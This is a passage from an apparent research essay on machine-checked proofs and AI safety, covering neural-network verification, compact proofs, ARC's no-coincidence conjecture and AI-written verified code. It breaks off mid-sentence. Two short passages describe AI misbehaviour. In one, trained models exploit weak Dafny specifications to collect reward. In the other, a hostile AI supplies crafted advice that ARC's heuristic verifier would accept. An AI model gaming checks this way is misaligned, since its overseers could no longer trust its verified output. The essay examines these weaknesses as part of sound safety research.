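Lean checks proofs but accepts any well-formed definition. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) presents a Lean proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem and claims that the proof provides "machine-checked guarantees" for AI alignment.

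The theorem is about preferences between lotteries, which give each outcome a probability. If the preferences satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), then each outcome has a number, its utility, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. To find the numbers, give the best outcome 1 and the worst 0. If a holiday in Rome is exactly as good as a 70% chance of Paris, the best, and a 30% chance of a remote village, the worst, then Rome gets 0.7. The numbers are unique except for the choice of scale and zero point, so 4 × utility + 1 works equally well and gives 5, 3.8 and 1. (Li's text, which Lean doesn't check, has 3.5 for Rome.)

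Li proves this for finitely many outcomes. The alignment claims rest on separate definitions, and these don't do what the text says. One is meant to make the AI defer to people. Write H(*p*, *r*) for "people prefer *p* to *r*" and A(*p*, *q*) for "the AI ranks *p* at least as high as *q*". The Lean code requires that

if H(*p*, *r*) implies H(*q*, *r*) for every *r*, then A(*p*, *q*).

Let *p* be human extinction and *q* a good future. If people consider something worse than extinction, they also consider it worse than a good future. The condition therefore holds, and the AI must rank extinction at least as high as a good future. The code has *p* and *q* swapped.

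The safety rule is meant to make the AI avoid catastrophes. It requires that for any lottery with some chance of catastrophe, there is a lottery that the AI ranks at least as high. But the two lotteries can be the same, and every lottery ranks at least as high as itself, so even an AI that ranks catastrophe above everything else obeys the rule.

Li declares the main result about learning rewards from data as an axiom instead of proving it. The axiom says that any reward model that fits a non-empty, consistent set of comparisons has complete and transitive preferences. As printed, this is false, because the code ties a model's preferences to its utilities only by default. A model that overrides the default can rank only the pairs in the data, which leaves its preferences incomplete. Applying the axiom to such a model proves `False`, from which Lean can derive anything. A function that should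 calculate utilities is also a placeholder that returns 0 for every outcome, although a comment in the code lists 0.85 for Apple shares.

A prover would have exposed the first two mistakes if someone had asked it whether an AI that ranks extinction highest can meet the definition. That person wouldn't need to be good at proofs, but would need to see that the question was worth asking.

### Whether machines can choose definitions

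Alex Altair's essay *Agent foundations* explains why choosing definitions is so hard in his field. Scientists look for theories that explain what people have observed, while mathematicians start from axioms that needn't describe anything real. Agent foundations uses mathematics to study powerful agents, which would be real but don't exist yet, and researchers aren't sure which mathematical objects represent them. Altair writes that he has never thought "what I need now is to run an experiment". He models his approach on the theory of computation, much of which Alan Turing and others worked out before anyone had built a modern computer.

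A commenter objects that computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea with a neat formal version, and that people remember the elegant mathematics that proved useful and forget the rest. The commenter also argues that humans and current AI models are agents to some degree, so a theory of agents should make testable predictions about them. Another reader replies that many basic scientific concepts, including Galileo's instantaneous velocity, began as pure thought, and that most experiments lead nowhere too. The commenter answers that scientists then tested those ideas and discarded many of them.

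This last answer is persuasive, and provers make it more important because they would let a small field produce far more theorems without giving it any more contact with real agents.

The same lack of feedback makes it hard to train a machine to choose definitions. Lean can check a proof attempt within seconds, and AlphaProof learned from millions of such checks. A definition's usefulness may become clear only decades later, from what people manage to do with it. Training on Lean's checks therefore makes a system better at step 4 but doesn't directly train it for step 2.

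Some people hope that a system that learns to prove theorems will also learn to propose good conjectures. A mathematician who has proved many theorems often gets better at guessing new ones, and a prover already has to invent lemmas. A conjecture is much like a lemma for a theorem that nobody has thought of yet, so a system that is good at inventing lemmas might become good at making conjectures, and eventually at writing definitions.

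Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that mathematicians have already used machine learning to find patterns, invent conjectures and disprove old ones. Burtsev, He and colleagues say in *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* (2026) that software can search systematically for counterexamples and propose intermediate steps. But Kearns and Roth, who are enthusiastic about these tools, say that the models still can't identify what is "interesting" or "useful".

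A developer could reward proxies for usefulness. Minimo, for example, rewards conjectures that are hard but provable. Another option is to reward a new definition by how much it shortens existing proofs. Both proxies can mislead; for instance, a definition can shorten many proofs in irrelevant mathematics.

Agreement between definitions is a better sign. In the 1930s, several people defined "computable" in very different ways, and proofs showed that their definitions covered exactly the same functions, which is a large part of why people trust them. A prover could compare rival definitions of an agent in the same way. If it kept finding systems on which they disagree, that would support the commenter's suspicion that computation was a lucky exception.

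## Proving properties of trained neural networks

Researchers can state a claim about a trained neural network's outputs without defining agency. They only need to describe the inputs the claim covers. They most often try to prove local robustness, which means that small changes to one particular input don't change the network's answer.

An image classifier gives each possible class a score and answers with the highest. Let *x*₀ be an image that the network correctly assigns to class *c*, and let *s*(*x*, *j*) be its score for class *j* on image *x*. The network is robust at *x*₀ if

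*s*(*x*, *c*) > *s*(*x*, *j*) for every class *j* ≠ *c* and every *x* within distance ε of *x*₀.

An image is a list of numbers, typically three colour values per pixel on a scale from 0 to 255. The distance here is the largest change to any one number. If ε is one step on the scale, people can hardly see the difference, but even a small image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3³⁰⁷² variants, or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶. A proof covers all of these variants, of which testing could check only a tiny fraction.

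### A network with two neurons

Suppose a network has a single input *x* and two hidden neurons,

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*) and *h*₂ = ReLU(−*x*),

where ReLU(*z*) is *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. The right class always scores 1.5, and the wrong class scores *h*₁ + *h*₂. Take *x*₀ = 0 and ε = 1. The claim is that the margin, 1.5 − *h*₁ − *h*₂, is positive whenever *x* is between −1 and 1.

The method that takes the least computation calculates a range for each quantity in turn. Both *x* and −*x* lie between −1 and 1, so *h*₁ and *h*₂ each lie between 0 and 1. The margin is therefore at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which doesn't prove the claim. These interval bounds fail because they allow both neurons to equal 1 at once, which no input can cause.

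Splitting into cases recovers the lost connection and proves the claim. If *x* ≥ 0, then *h*₁ = *x* and *h*₂ = 0, so the margin is 1.5 − *x*, which is at least 0.5. If *x* ≤ 0, then *h*₁ = 0 and *h*₂ = −*x*, so the margin is 1.5 + *x*, which is also at least 0.5.

A third method uses linear bounds to avoid the split. For *x* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) is at most (*x* + 1)/2, and ReLU(−*x*) is at most (1 − *x*)/2. These bounds add up to 1, so the margin is at least 0.5. Linear bounds take slightly more computation than intervals, but they retain information about how each neuron depends on the input.

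Interval bounds can still be enough for some networks. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes results showing that, for any network, one can build another that behaves almost identically and for which interval bounds work. But the new network is likely to be exponentially large.

### Why the cost grows

In larger networks, linear bounds lose information too, and the verifier has to split the problem into cases. It may need to split on any neuron whose input can be either positive or negative within the allowed range. Fifty such neurons give up to 2⁵⁰ cases, or about a quadrillion.

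In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem of verifying neural networks is NP-complete. A solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but no known method always finds one quickly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test networks that each encode a logic puzzle. Each true-or-false variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. A condition such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*" can become the neuron ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*), which equals 1 for the one combination of true-or-false values that breaks the condition and 0 for the other seven. Further neurons detect inputs strictly between 0 and 1. A verifier that can determine whether some input triggers neither kind of neuron can therefore solve the puzzle.

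A claim that a network is robust is harder to back up than a claim that it isn't. One bad input shows that a network isn't robust, and anyone can confirm this by running the network. A proof that it is robust may have to go through a huge number of cases. Most computer scientists believe that NP and coNP differ, which would mean that some true robustness claims have no short proof for even a perfect prover to find.

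Verifiers do better than this worst case suggests. The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, starts from linear bounds like those in the example. ReLU(*z*) also never falls below the line α*z*, for any slope α from 0 to 1, and the program adjusts these slopes to make the final bound as tight as it can. If that bound is too loose, the program splits an undecided neuron into its two cases and computes new bounds that build in each case's assumption, which is the β part of the method. It drops the cases that the bounds settle and splits the rest again, running many cases at once on a graphics processor.

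### What verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which the organizers run all verifiers on hardware of equal cost. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 results cover 13 verifiers. The main track had 3,373 problems on 467 networks, and α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them (94%), proving 1,982 claims and finding counterexamples to the other 1,182.

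| Networks | Parameters | Property | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | All points in a box of encoded sentences get the same class | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ten rules about which turn to advise | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Robustness, ε of one colour step | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | Robustness, ε of 1 to 15 steps | 36 of 45 |
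| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Robustness | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | Robustness | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Robustness to changes in one pixel, several or all | 18 of 18 |

The tiny sentence classifiers, which account for almost a third of the problems, raise the overall figure to 94%. Without them, α,β-CROWN solved 91%. Finding a counterexample also counts as solving a problem. All 36 solved traffic-sign problems were solved this way, and no verifier proved any of those networks robust for any image.

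A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN had no trouble with the largest network in the table but failed on more than a third of the problems with vision transformers, which have about 2,000 times fewer parameters. The number of undecided neurons matters more, and it depends on the network's architecture, its training and the range of inputs. A verifier can also split the range of inputs instead of the neurons, which works well for networks with few inputs, such as the collision-avoidance networks, which have five.

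Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give figures for one such network, which sorts small images into ten classes. With ε set to two colour steps, it classifies 83.5% of test images correctly and is provably robust on 66.0%. A related network trained with ε set to eight colour steps classifies 57.2% correctly and is provably robust on 35.5%.

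Frontier models are far larger than anything in the competition. The leading AI companies mostly keep the sizes of their current models secret, but OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020. That is about 1,300 times as many as VGG-16 and more than two million times as many as the vision transformers, whose architecture is closer to a language model's. Even AlphaProof's network, with 3 billion parameters, is more than 20 times the size of VGG-16.

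Local robustness is also a weak property, because a proof about one photo covers only near-copies of that photo. For a language model, it isn't clear what would count as a near-copy of a prompt, since changing a single word can reverse a sentence's meaning.

### Whether the verifiers are right

A verifier can give wrong answers if its program has bugs. The competition organizers counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample, and 58 from another verifier. α,β-CROWN had one such answer. Vibecheck, which came second with 3,108 problems solved, had none, although its two developers built it in two months with the coding tool Claude Code.

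These counts can miss errors, because the organizers usually catch a false answer of "holds" only when another verifier finds a counterexample. On the vision transformer problems, a verifier called ACT reported that all 200 properties held, while α,β-CROWN could confirm only 123. ACT may be right, but a program that always answered "holds" would have got the same perfect score, because the designers had removed the problems with easily found counterexamples and no verifier found any among the rest.

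Another problem is that verifiers often reason about exact numbers, but computers round at every step, so a network can behave slightly differently from its mathematical description. In 2026 the organizers tightened their rules after finding that two opposite answers to the same problem could both count as correct. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) aims to verify the rounded arithmetic itself by reasoning about the network's C code. The largest networks in the paper have 170,000 parameters.

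### Proofs that use an understanding of the network

Verifiers like α,β-CROWN require a network's weights but not an explanation of how it works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether such an explanation makes proofs shorter. Mechanistic interpretability means trying to work out from a network's weights what algorithm it has learned. Gross and colleagues use that algorithm to prove something about the network itself, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro would rewrite it as code.

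Their networks are very small transformers that receive four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and have to output the largest. The researchers trained 151 of them from different random starting points, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. The property to prove is a lower bound on accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs, so it is global rather than local.

A transformer of this type gives each of the four numbers a weight and takes a weighted average of what it has stored about them. The trained networks give each number about 3.4 times the weight they would give a number smaller by one. For the input 12, 40, 41, 7, the number 41 gets about 77% of the weight and 40 gets almost all the rest. The network then outputs the number that contributes most to the average.

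Each proof has two parts. The first is a general theorem that a certain program, given the weights of any network of this design, never returns a number higher than the network's true accuracy. The second is a record of running that program on one network. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

Gross and colleagues devised 102 such programs, including these:

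| Proof strategy | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Reduce to inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat all much smaller numbers alike | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same without the "mean+diff" trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second strategy relies on the weighted average. If the network is right on every input made up of the largest number, the last number and copies of one other number, it is also right on inputs that mix several other numbers, because a mixture's average lies between the averages of the unmixed inputs. This observation makes the proof about four million times shorter and weakens the guarantee by less than five percentage points.

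The third strategy also uses the fact that much smaller numbers get very little weight, so the proof can assume the worst about all of them together instead of examining each one. This saves another factor of 16 but loses 25 points.

The mean+diff trick deals with the same mistake that made interval bounds fail. Suppose *y* and *z* can each be 0 or 1, and a proof needs the minimum of 10*y* + (*z* − 10*y*). The sum is just *z*, so its minimum is 0. Minimizing the two terms separately gives a bound of −10, because the first term is smallest (0) at *y* = 0 and the second (−10) at *y* = 1. The trick replaces *z* in the second term with its average, 0.5, and moves the result, 0.5 − 10*y*, to the first term. The first term is then 0.5 for every *y*, and the second becomes *z* − 0.5, which is at least −0.5. The two minimums now add up to 0, the exact answer.

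Overall, shorter proofs needed more understanding but gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs of the same length, the quality of the explanation also mattered. Some strategies treat the network's weighting as depending only on the size of each number, and their bounds tended to be tighter for networks where this is closer to the truth, though the correlation was only moderate.

The main obstacle was what the researchers call structureless noise, the many small irregularities in a trained network that fit no explanation. A proof has to allow for them combining in the worst possible way. Suppose there are 10,000 independent errors, each 0.01 in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. Their sum will typically be around 1, but in the worst case it is 100. In the experiment, Gross and colleagues simplified four matrices that the network multiplies together. The actual error in the product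 was small, but the worst-case estimate was orders of magnitude larger, and the resulting bound on accuracy was worthless.

This is a bad sign for larger networks, since the ones tested had only one layer and errors in larger ones have more layers to pass through. The tested networks also lacked components that language models normally have. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists two follow-up papers that take the method further. It presents compact proofs mainly as a way to grade explanations, where a good explanation yields a short proof of a tight bound. Compact proofs would still be useful for this even if nobody ever proves anything about a frontier model.

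### Explanations that are not proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the work of Gross and colleagues, describes its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability and formal verification. However, it responds to the noise problem by looking for heuristic explanations instead of proofs. These explanations give good reason to believe something without ruling out every exception. For example, researchers may treat the 10,000 errors as independent until someone finds a reason why they aren't, and estimate their sum at around 1.

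ARC wants algorithms to be able to use these explanations, even if people don't understand them. For example, an algorithm could use them to estimate the probability of a disastrous output that is too rare to show up in tests, or to detect when a network produces a normal-looking output for an abnormal reason.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, by Eric Neyman, gives a reason to expect that such explanations always exist. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that if an outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, even if they couldn't find a proof. A trained network that does far better than a random one is also a surprising mathematical object, so it should have an explanation.

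ARC turned this idea into a formal conjecture about circuits. A reversible circuit *C* takes 3*n* bits and returns 3*n* bits, and different inputs always give different outputs. Let P(*C*) be the property that no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros.

**Computational no-coincidence conjecture.** There is an algorithm V that takes a reversible circuit *C* and a string of advice π, runs in polynomial time, and meets two conditions:

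- For every *C* with the property P(*C*), some π of length polynomial in the size of *C* makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits *C*, no π makes V accept.

"Polynomial" means that the time or length grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size, which rules out trying all inputs. To see why P(*C*) would be an outrageous coincidence, treat the circuit as a random shuffling of all strings. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in *n* zeros, and each has a chance of 2⁻ⁿ of giving an output that does too. The chance that none of them does is about

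(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ),

which for *n* = 10 is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits nevertheless have the property, for a clear reason. A circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones, and the advice for it could just point this out. According to the conjecture, there is always a reason of this sort, and V can check it.

V is weaker than a proof checker because it may accept circuits that lack the property. Suppose a circuit passes the first *n* bits through unchanged and scrambles the rest. Then only 2ⁿ cases matter, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of violating the property, so the circuit has the property with probability of about 1/e, or 37%. V has to accept every such circuit that has the property, and it may have to accept the other 63% too, because there may be no other visible difference between them.

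If V had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which few experts believe. The equivalence holds because P(*C*) can encode any logic puzzle. For any puzzle, one can build a circuit that copies a proposed solution and a block of zeros to its output, but flips the zeros if the solution is wrong. This circuit has the property if and only if the puzzle has no solution.

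The conjecture appears to be open. It's formal enough to give to a prover, but neither a proof nor a disproof looks easy. If fewer than 1% of random circuits have the property, a disproof would also show that NP ≠ coNP and therefore that P ≠ NP, which is a Millennium Prize Problem. ARC suspects that if the conjecture is true, it can't be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics, because they can't rule out a circuit that has the property purely by chance. The most useful result a prover might find is a V that meets both conditions in a trivial way, which would force ARC to reword the conjecture. An earlier version, about circuits that always output 1, failed like this because V could ignore the advice and test a few random inputs.

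*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. To call a neural network's behaviour an outrageous coincidence, one must first work out what a random network would do. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) study this in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, moving from circuits to neural networks. They prove that very wide random networks have nearly independent outputs exactly when the non-linear function in each neuron averages zero over normally distributed inputs. ReLU doesn't meet this condition because it averages about 0.4, but subtracting this average gives a function that does.

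Someone also has to decide which coincidences are surprising enough to need an explanation. In a comment, Jacob Hilton of ARC proposes judging this by the length of the coincidence's description. About 1,000 possible coincidences can be described in 10 bits. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck, and there is no need to look for an explanation of those.

ARC has moved on to a more practical goal. *Low probability estimation* describes its conjecture that an algorithm that uses a network's structure can estimate any quantity at least as well as random sampling can. The team is studying this on small networks with random weights and has not yet extended the work to trained networks.

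Heuristic explanations may well work for larger networks than proofs do, but unlike proofs, they aren't safe to accept from a hostile source. The conjecture only requires V to reject 99% of random circuits, and a hostile system wouldn't pick its circuits at random. It could pick one that lacks the property and passes the first *n* bits through unchanged, and supply advice that V accepts. ARC's approach therefore seems better suited to explanations that people find with their own algorithms than to ones from an AI system they don't trust.

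### What a strong prover could add

The clearest gap is in certificates. A counterexample proves itself, but "the property holds" currently rests on a large program that may have bugs. Ladner and colleagues name proofs for these answers as a longer-term goal of the competition. For the network with two neurons, Lean can check such a proof:

```lean
theorem robust (x : ℝ) (lo : -1 ≤ x) (hi : x ≤ 1) :
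    0 < 3 / 2 - max x 0 - max (-x) 0 := by
  rcases le_total 0 x with h | h
  · rw [max_eq_left h, max_eq_right (show -x ≤ 0 by linarith)]
    linarith
  · rw [max_eq_right h, max_eq_left (show 0 ≤ -x by linarith)]
    linarith
```

ReLU appears here as `max x 0`. The `rcases` tactic splits on the sign of *x*. In each case, `rw` replaces both ReLUs with their values, and `linarith`, a tactic for linear inequalities, does the arithmetic. A certificate for a real network would have the same form, with a list of case splits and a short calculation for each case, but the list could be enormous.

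Real networks probably won't fit into Lean in this way. Daggitt (2026) warns in slides that just writing a network down can crash a proof assistant, since even small networks have tens of millions of parameters. A more realistic plan is to write a small separate checker for certificates and use Lean to prove the checker correct.

A prover could also choose better case splits. Two undecided neurons can give four cases, but in the example the sign of *x* settles both neurons, so two cases are enough. In a large network, good choices like this could save an exponential amount of work.

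The largest gains might come from new lemmas. In the work of Gross and colleagues, people had to come up with the observation about weighted averages that shortened the proof by a factor of four million. A proof-only system could search for more such observations. It would write a program and prove that the program never overestimates accuracy, for any weights. This task suits such a system unusually well because it requires no knowledge of the world, and a computer can calculate both measures of success, the length of the proof and the tightness of the bound.

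The networks themselves limit what any prover can do. If a network isn't robust, the most a prover can do is find a counterexample. If a property holds only because thousands of irregularities happen to cancel, it may have no short proof. Honesty can't be proved yet, because nobody has written a formula that is true of a language model's weights exactly when the model is honest.

The competition's sentence classifiers show how far away this is. Some of them are meant to recognize when a user asks a chatbot whether it is a robot, so that the chatbot can answer truthfully. The designers took such questions, generated misspelled and reworded versions, and used a language model to turn each version into 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box around these points. The property to be proved is that the classifier recognizes every point in the box. Across these boxes and similar ones for medical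 questions, the property held in 418 cases and failed in 662. Some of the failures may not matter, because a point in the box might not correspond to any sentence. The proofs cover only a classifier with 4,000 parameters, not the language model that encodes the question or the chatbot that answers it.

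## Code delivered with a proof

Ordinary programs are easier to prove things about than trained networks, because programmers can write code with the proof in mind. The work starts with a specification, which is easy to make too weak even for a simple program.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose someone needs a program that sorts lists of numbers, and specifies that each number in the output must be no larger than any number after it. This Lean program meets the specification:

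```lean
def badSort (_ : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem badSort_sorted (l : List Nat) :
    List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) (badSort l) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

`List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·)` expresses the requirement about order. `badSort` is useless because it ignores its input and returns the empty list, but its proof is valid, since the empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order.

The specification also has to connect the output to the input. "Contains the same numbers" is too weak, because it lets a program turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. The usual condition is that the output is a permutation of the input, meaning that every number appears in both equally often. `badSort` violates this for every list except the empty one. Insertion sort meets both conditions:

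```lean
def ins (a : Nat) : List Nat → List Nat
  | [] => [a]
  | b :: l => if a ≤ b then a :: b :: l else b :: ins a l

def isort : List Nat → List Nat
  | [] => []
  | a :: l => ins a (isort l)

theorem isort_correct (l : List Nat) :
    List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) (isort l) ∧ List.Perm (isort l) l := by
  sorry
```

Here `b :: l` is the list that starts with `b` and continues with `l`. The function `ins` puts a number in front of the first one that is at least as large, and `isort` inserts the numbers one at a time. The `sorry` marks the gap that a prover has to fill, which takes three steps:

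1. Inserting *a* into a list gives a permutation of *a* followed by that list, because `ins` only moves *a* past smaller numbers.
2. Inserting *a* into a sorted list gives a sorted list. If *a* is at most the first number *b*, it goes in front, and everything after *b* is at least *b*. Otherwise *b* stays in front, and by step 1 the rest contains only *a* and the old numbers, all of which are at least *b*.
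3. `isort` starts from the empty list, which is sorted, so both properties hold after every insertion.

A list of numbers has only one sorted permutation, so the specification now determines the output, but it still doesn't limit the running time. A program that tries every order of 20 numbers until it finds the sorted one also meets the specification, but it may need 20! attempts, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸.

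AI systems do find the equivalent of `badSort`. Tan trained open-source models to write Dafny programs and rewarded them when the verifier accepted the result. The average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1% of the maximum, but partly because the models exploited weak specifications. After he removed the faulty tasks and let the model revise its work using the verifier's messages, training raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

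### What verification cost before AI

Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that they had verified the operating-system kernel seL4, which had about 8,700 lines of C, with about 200,000 lines of Isabelle proof. The proof took about 20 person-years, including roughly nine for reusable tools and libraries. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) cites the team's own comparison that proving took about ten times as long as design and programming. At 220 working days a year, 20 person-years works out to about two lines of verified C per person per day.

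The 2009 theorem shows that the C code does only what an abstract description of the kernel allows. Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and several hundred lines of assembly were correct.

CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, comes with a proof in Coq, now called Rocq, that the compiled program behaves as the source code prescribes. The proof took about 100,000 lines of Coq and six person-years. In 2011, other researchers tested many compilers on randomly generated C programs. They found no bugs in the verified parts of CompCert, but found some in its unverified front end.

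The American defence research agency DARPA tested verified components in vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. One vehicle was an unmanned version of Boeing's Little Bird helicopter, with seL4 separating the programs on its mission computer. DARPA gave a team of professional attackers control of a less critical part of the system, and in six weeks they failed to reach the flight controls. The test shows what one team could do in that time, but it does not prove that the helicopter was secure. Most of the helicopter's software was unverified. The test does illustrate a strategy that takes less work than verifying everything, which is to verify the software that separates the programs.

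### Benchmarks for verified code

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) measured how well general models could write a program and its proof from a formal specification. The paper calls this vericoding, in contrast to "vibe coding" from a description in ordinary language. The tasks used the languages Dafny, Lean, and Verus, which verifies programs written in Rust. Models usually had five attempts per task and saw the error messages from each failed attempt.

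| Tasks | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, solved by at least one of nine models | 82% | 44% | 27% |
| All, best single model | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 17.9% (GPT-5) |
| 172 tasks translated from Verus, at least one model | 95.9% | 77.9% | 44.2% |
| 62 tasks on arithmetic with very large numbers, at least one model | 48.4% | 4.8% | 12.9% |

The first two rows compare somewhat different sets of tasks, but Dafny also leads in the last two, where the tasks are the same. Dafny and Verus pass routine logic to an automatic solver, whereas a Lean user must direct more of the proof. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that the models' Lean training was mostly in mathematics. They also point out that a person writing Lean sees the proof state constantly, while the models saw it only five times.

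In one of their smaller experiments, which is relevant to proof-only systems, they added a plain-language description to each specification in one set of tasks. Success rates didn't improve significantly and may have fallen slightly. This suggests that writing a small program from a good specification takes little knowledge of what the program is for. The evidence is modest because the models had been trained on a lot of text and could probably recognize many problems from the specification alone.

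Two smaller Lean benchmarks have received more attention since. *VERINA* (2025) has 189 tasks, which its developers describe as simple, standalone problems. Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CLEVER*, set 161 problems that each ask for a specification as well as a program that provably meets it. Later studies have mostly tested only the proofs. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, collect the results and add those of their own system, EasyProver:

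| System | VERINA | CLEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Best result in the original VERINA study | 4.9% | – |
| General models, 128 attempts | 10.6–19.6% | 11.2–23.6% |
| Specialized provers, 128 attempts | 15.9–24.3% | 23.0–25.5% |
| Goedel-Code-Prover (specialized) | 68.8% | 54.0% |
| Harmonic's Aristotle (specialized) | 84.7% proved, 96.8% resolved | – |
| Logical Intelligence's Aleph | 100% | – |
| EasyProver (general model) | 100% resolved | 79.0% resolved |

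"Resolved" means either proved or refuted. Harmonic resolved 183 of VERINA's statements, proving 160 and refuting the other 23 (12% of the benchmark). Those 23 statements were false as written in Lean, so no prover could have proved every statement. EasyProver's figure for CLEVER covers only the 143 tasks that Ganguly and colleagues could translate to a recent version of Lean.

EasyProver runs Anthropic's general model Fable 5 without further training. An agent can start other agents, each with its own copy of the project, to try a different approach or prove a lemma. These agents report only what they found, so the first agent doesn't have to read their failed attempts. The hardest proofs took more than 300 agents. A general model therefore shares the top score on VERINA and holds the highest one on CLEVER, though different scoring rules make the CLEVER lead uncertain. Ganguly and colleagues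 didn't test Fable 5 without the surrounding system, so nobody knows how much each contributed. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of CLEVER, reports the same order from a small preliminary test: agents built on Claude Code came first, Aristotle was close behind, and specialized models that write a whole proof at once trailed.

The same run covered 600 proof obligations from NTP4VC, a benchmark that comes from industrial verification. EasyProver resolved 597 of them. In an earlier study of the benchmark, no system had proved more than 3%.

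Ganguly and colleagues then made a harder test. They had a model write Rust solutions to programming problems, translated these into Lean with a tool called Aeneas, and had another agent write statements about them. EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 statements, with up to 30 minutes for each. Some of the unproved statements may be false. The proofs are difficult because they must account for real machine arithmetic. Lean's natural numbers have no upper limit, but a 32-bit number in Rust can't exceed 4,294,967,295, so a proof about a running total must also show that the total never exceeds this limit. Every array access needs a similar argument.

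### Larger programs

A benchmark task is usually one function, while a large project involves many definitions that have to fit together. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the formal verification company Galois, describes an early attempt to use AI for such a project. In 2025, a Galois researcher had Claude Code formalize a 2009 paper that the researcher had co-written about programs that run several threads at once. The researcher wrote almost no Lean and acted as a project manager, asking for one stage at a time.

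The result was 2,535 lines of Lean, about half of what the plan called for. The researcher thought the work had probably taken longer than it would have by hand. Claude usually got a change roughly right and then needed further instructions, and it fairly often got stuck and repeated the same failing approach. The rarest mistakes were the most damaging. Claude would misunderstand a concept in a way that caused no error in Lean, write the misunderstanding into comments, and rely on those comments later. An expert had to notice this and undo it.

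Newer models have needed less help. Lean (2026) reports that Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for smart contracts, with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. A borrow checker rejects programs that might misuse references to data. The formalization has 39,000 lines and took 27 working days. Sergey estimated that it would have taken five to six months without AI. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but Sergey still had to supply new proof strategies. The part about function calls alone took him two days.

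That is about 1,400 lines a day, compared with about 45 lines of proof per person per working day for the seL4 team. The comparison overstates AI's advantage, because the seL4 figure includes time spent building the tools and a machine-written proof may be longer than it needs to be. Sergey's own estimate implies a speed-up of four or five times.

Proving small pieces of code correct now takes very little time or money. On the blog ImperialViolet, a programmer describes writing a Lean function that builds a table for decompressing Zstandard files. Several AI models could prove that the table always has the right size and that a decoder following it can never jump to an entry that doesn't exist, along with two subtler properties. This took about 20 minutes and a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. However, the models had to rewrite some of the function to make the proofs manageable, and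 the finished decompressor was ten times slower than the standard one.

Work on whole code bases has been less successful. Tan built a benchmark from a project to verify curve25519-dalek, a cryptography library that the messaging app Signal uses. He calls his preliminary results on the benchmark weak.

### lean-zip and the fault beneath it

The best-known verified program written by AI is lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib. Leonardo de Moura describes its development in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). Kim Morrison, who works on Lean, had Claude write a readable implementation, run it against zlib's tests, and then state and prove its main properties. A faster version, with a proof that it behaves identically to the readable one, was still in progress in February 2026.

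AI Engineer (2026) puts the project at 32,000 lines of proof and about a week of work. De Moura says Claude needed "minimal human guidance". *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) counts about 660 Claude Code sessions. People had proved this kind of result before. As part of a doctoral thesis, Senjak (2018) wrote a compressor and decompressor for the same format in Coq and proved that one reverses the other.

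The main theorem in lean-zip is that

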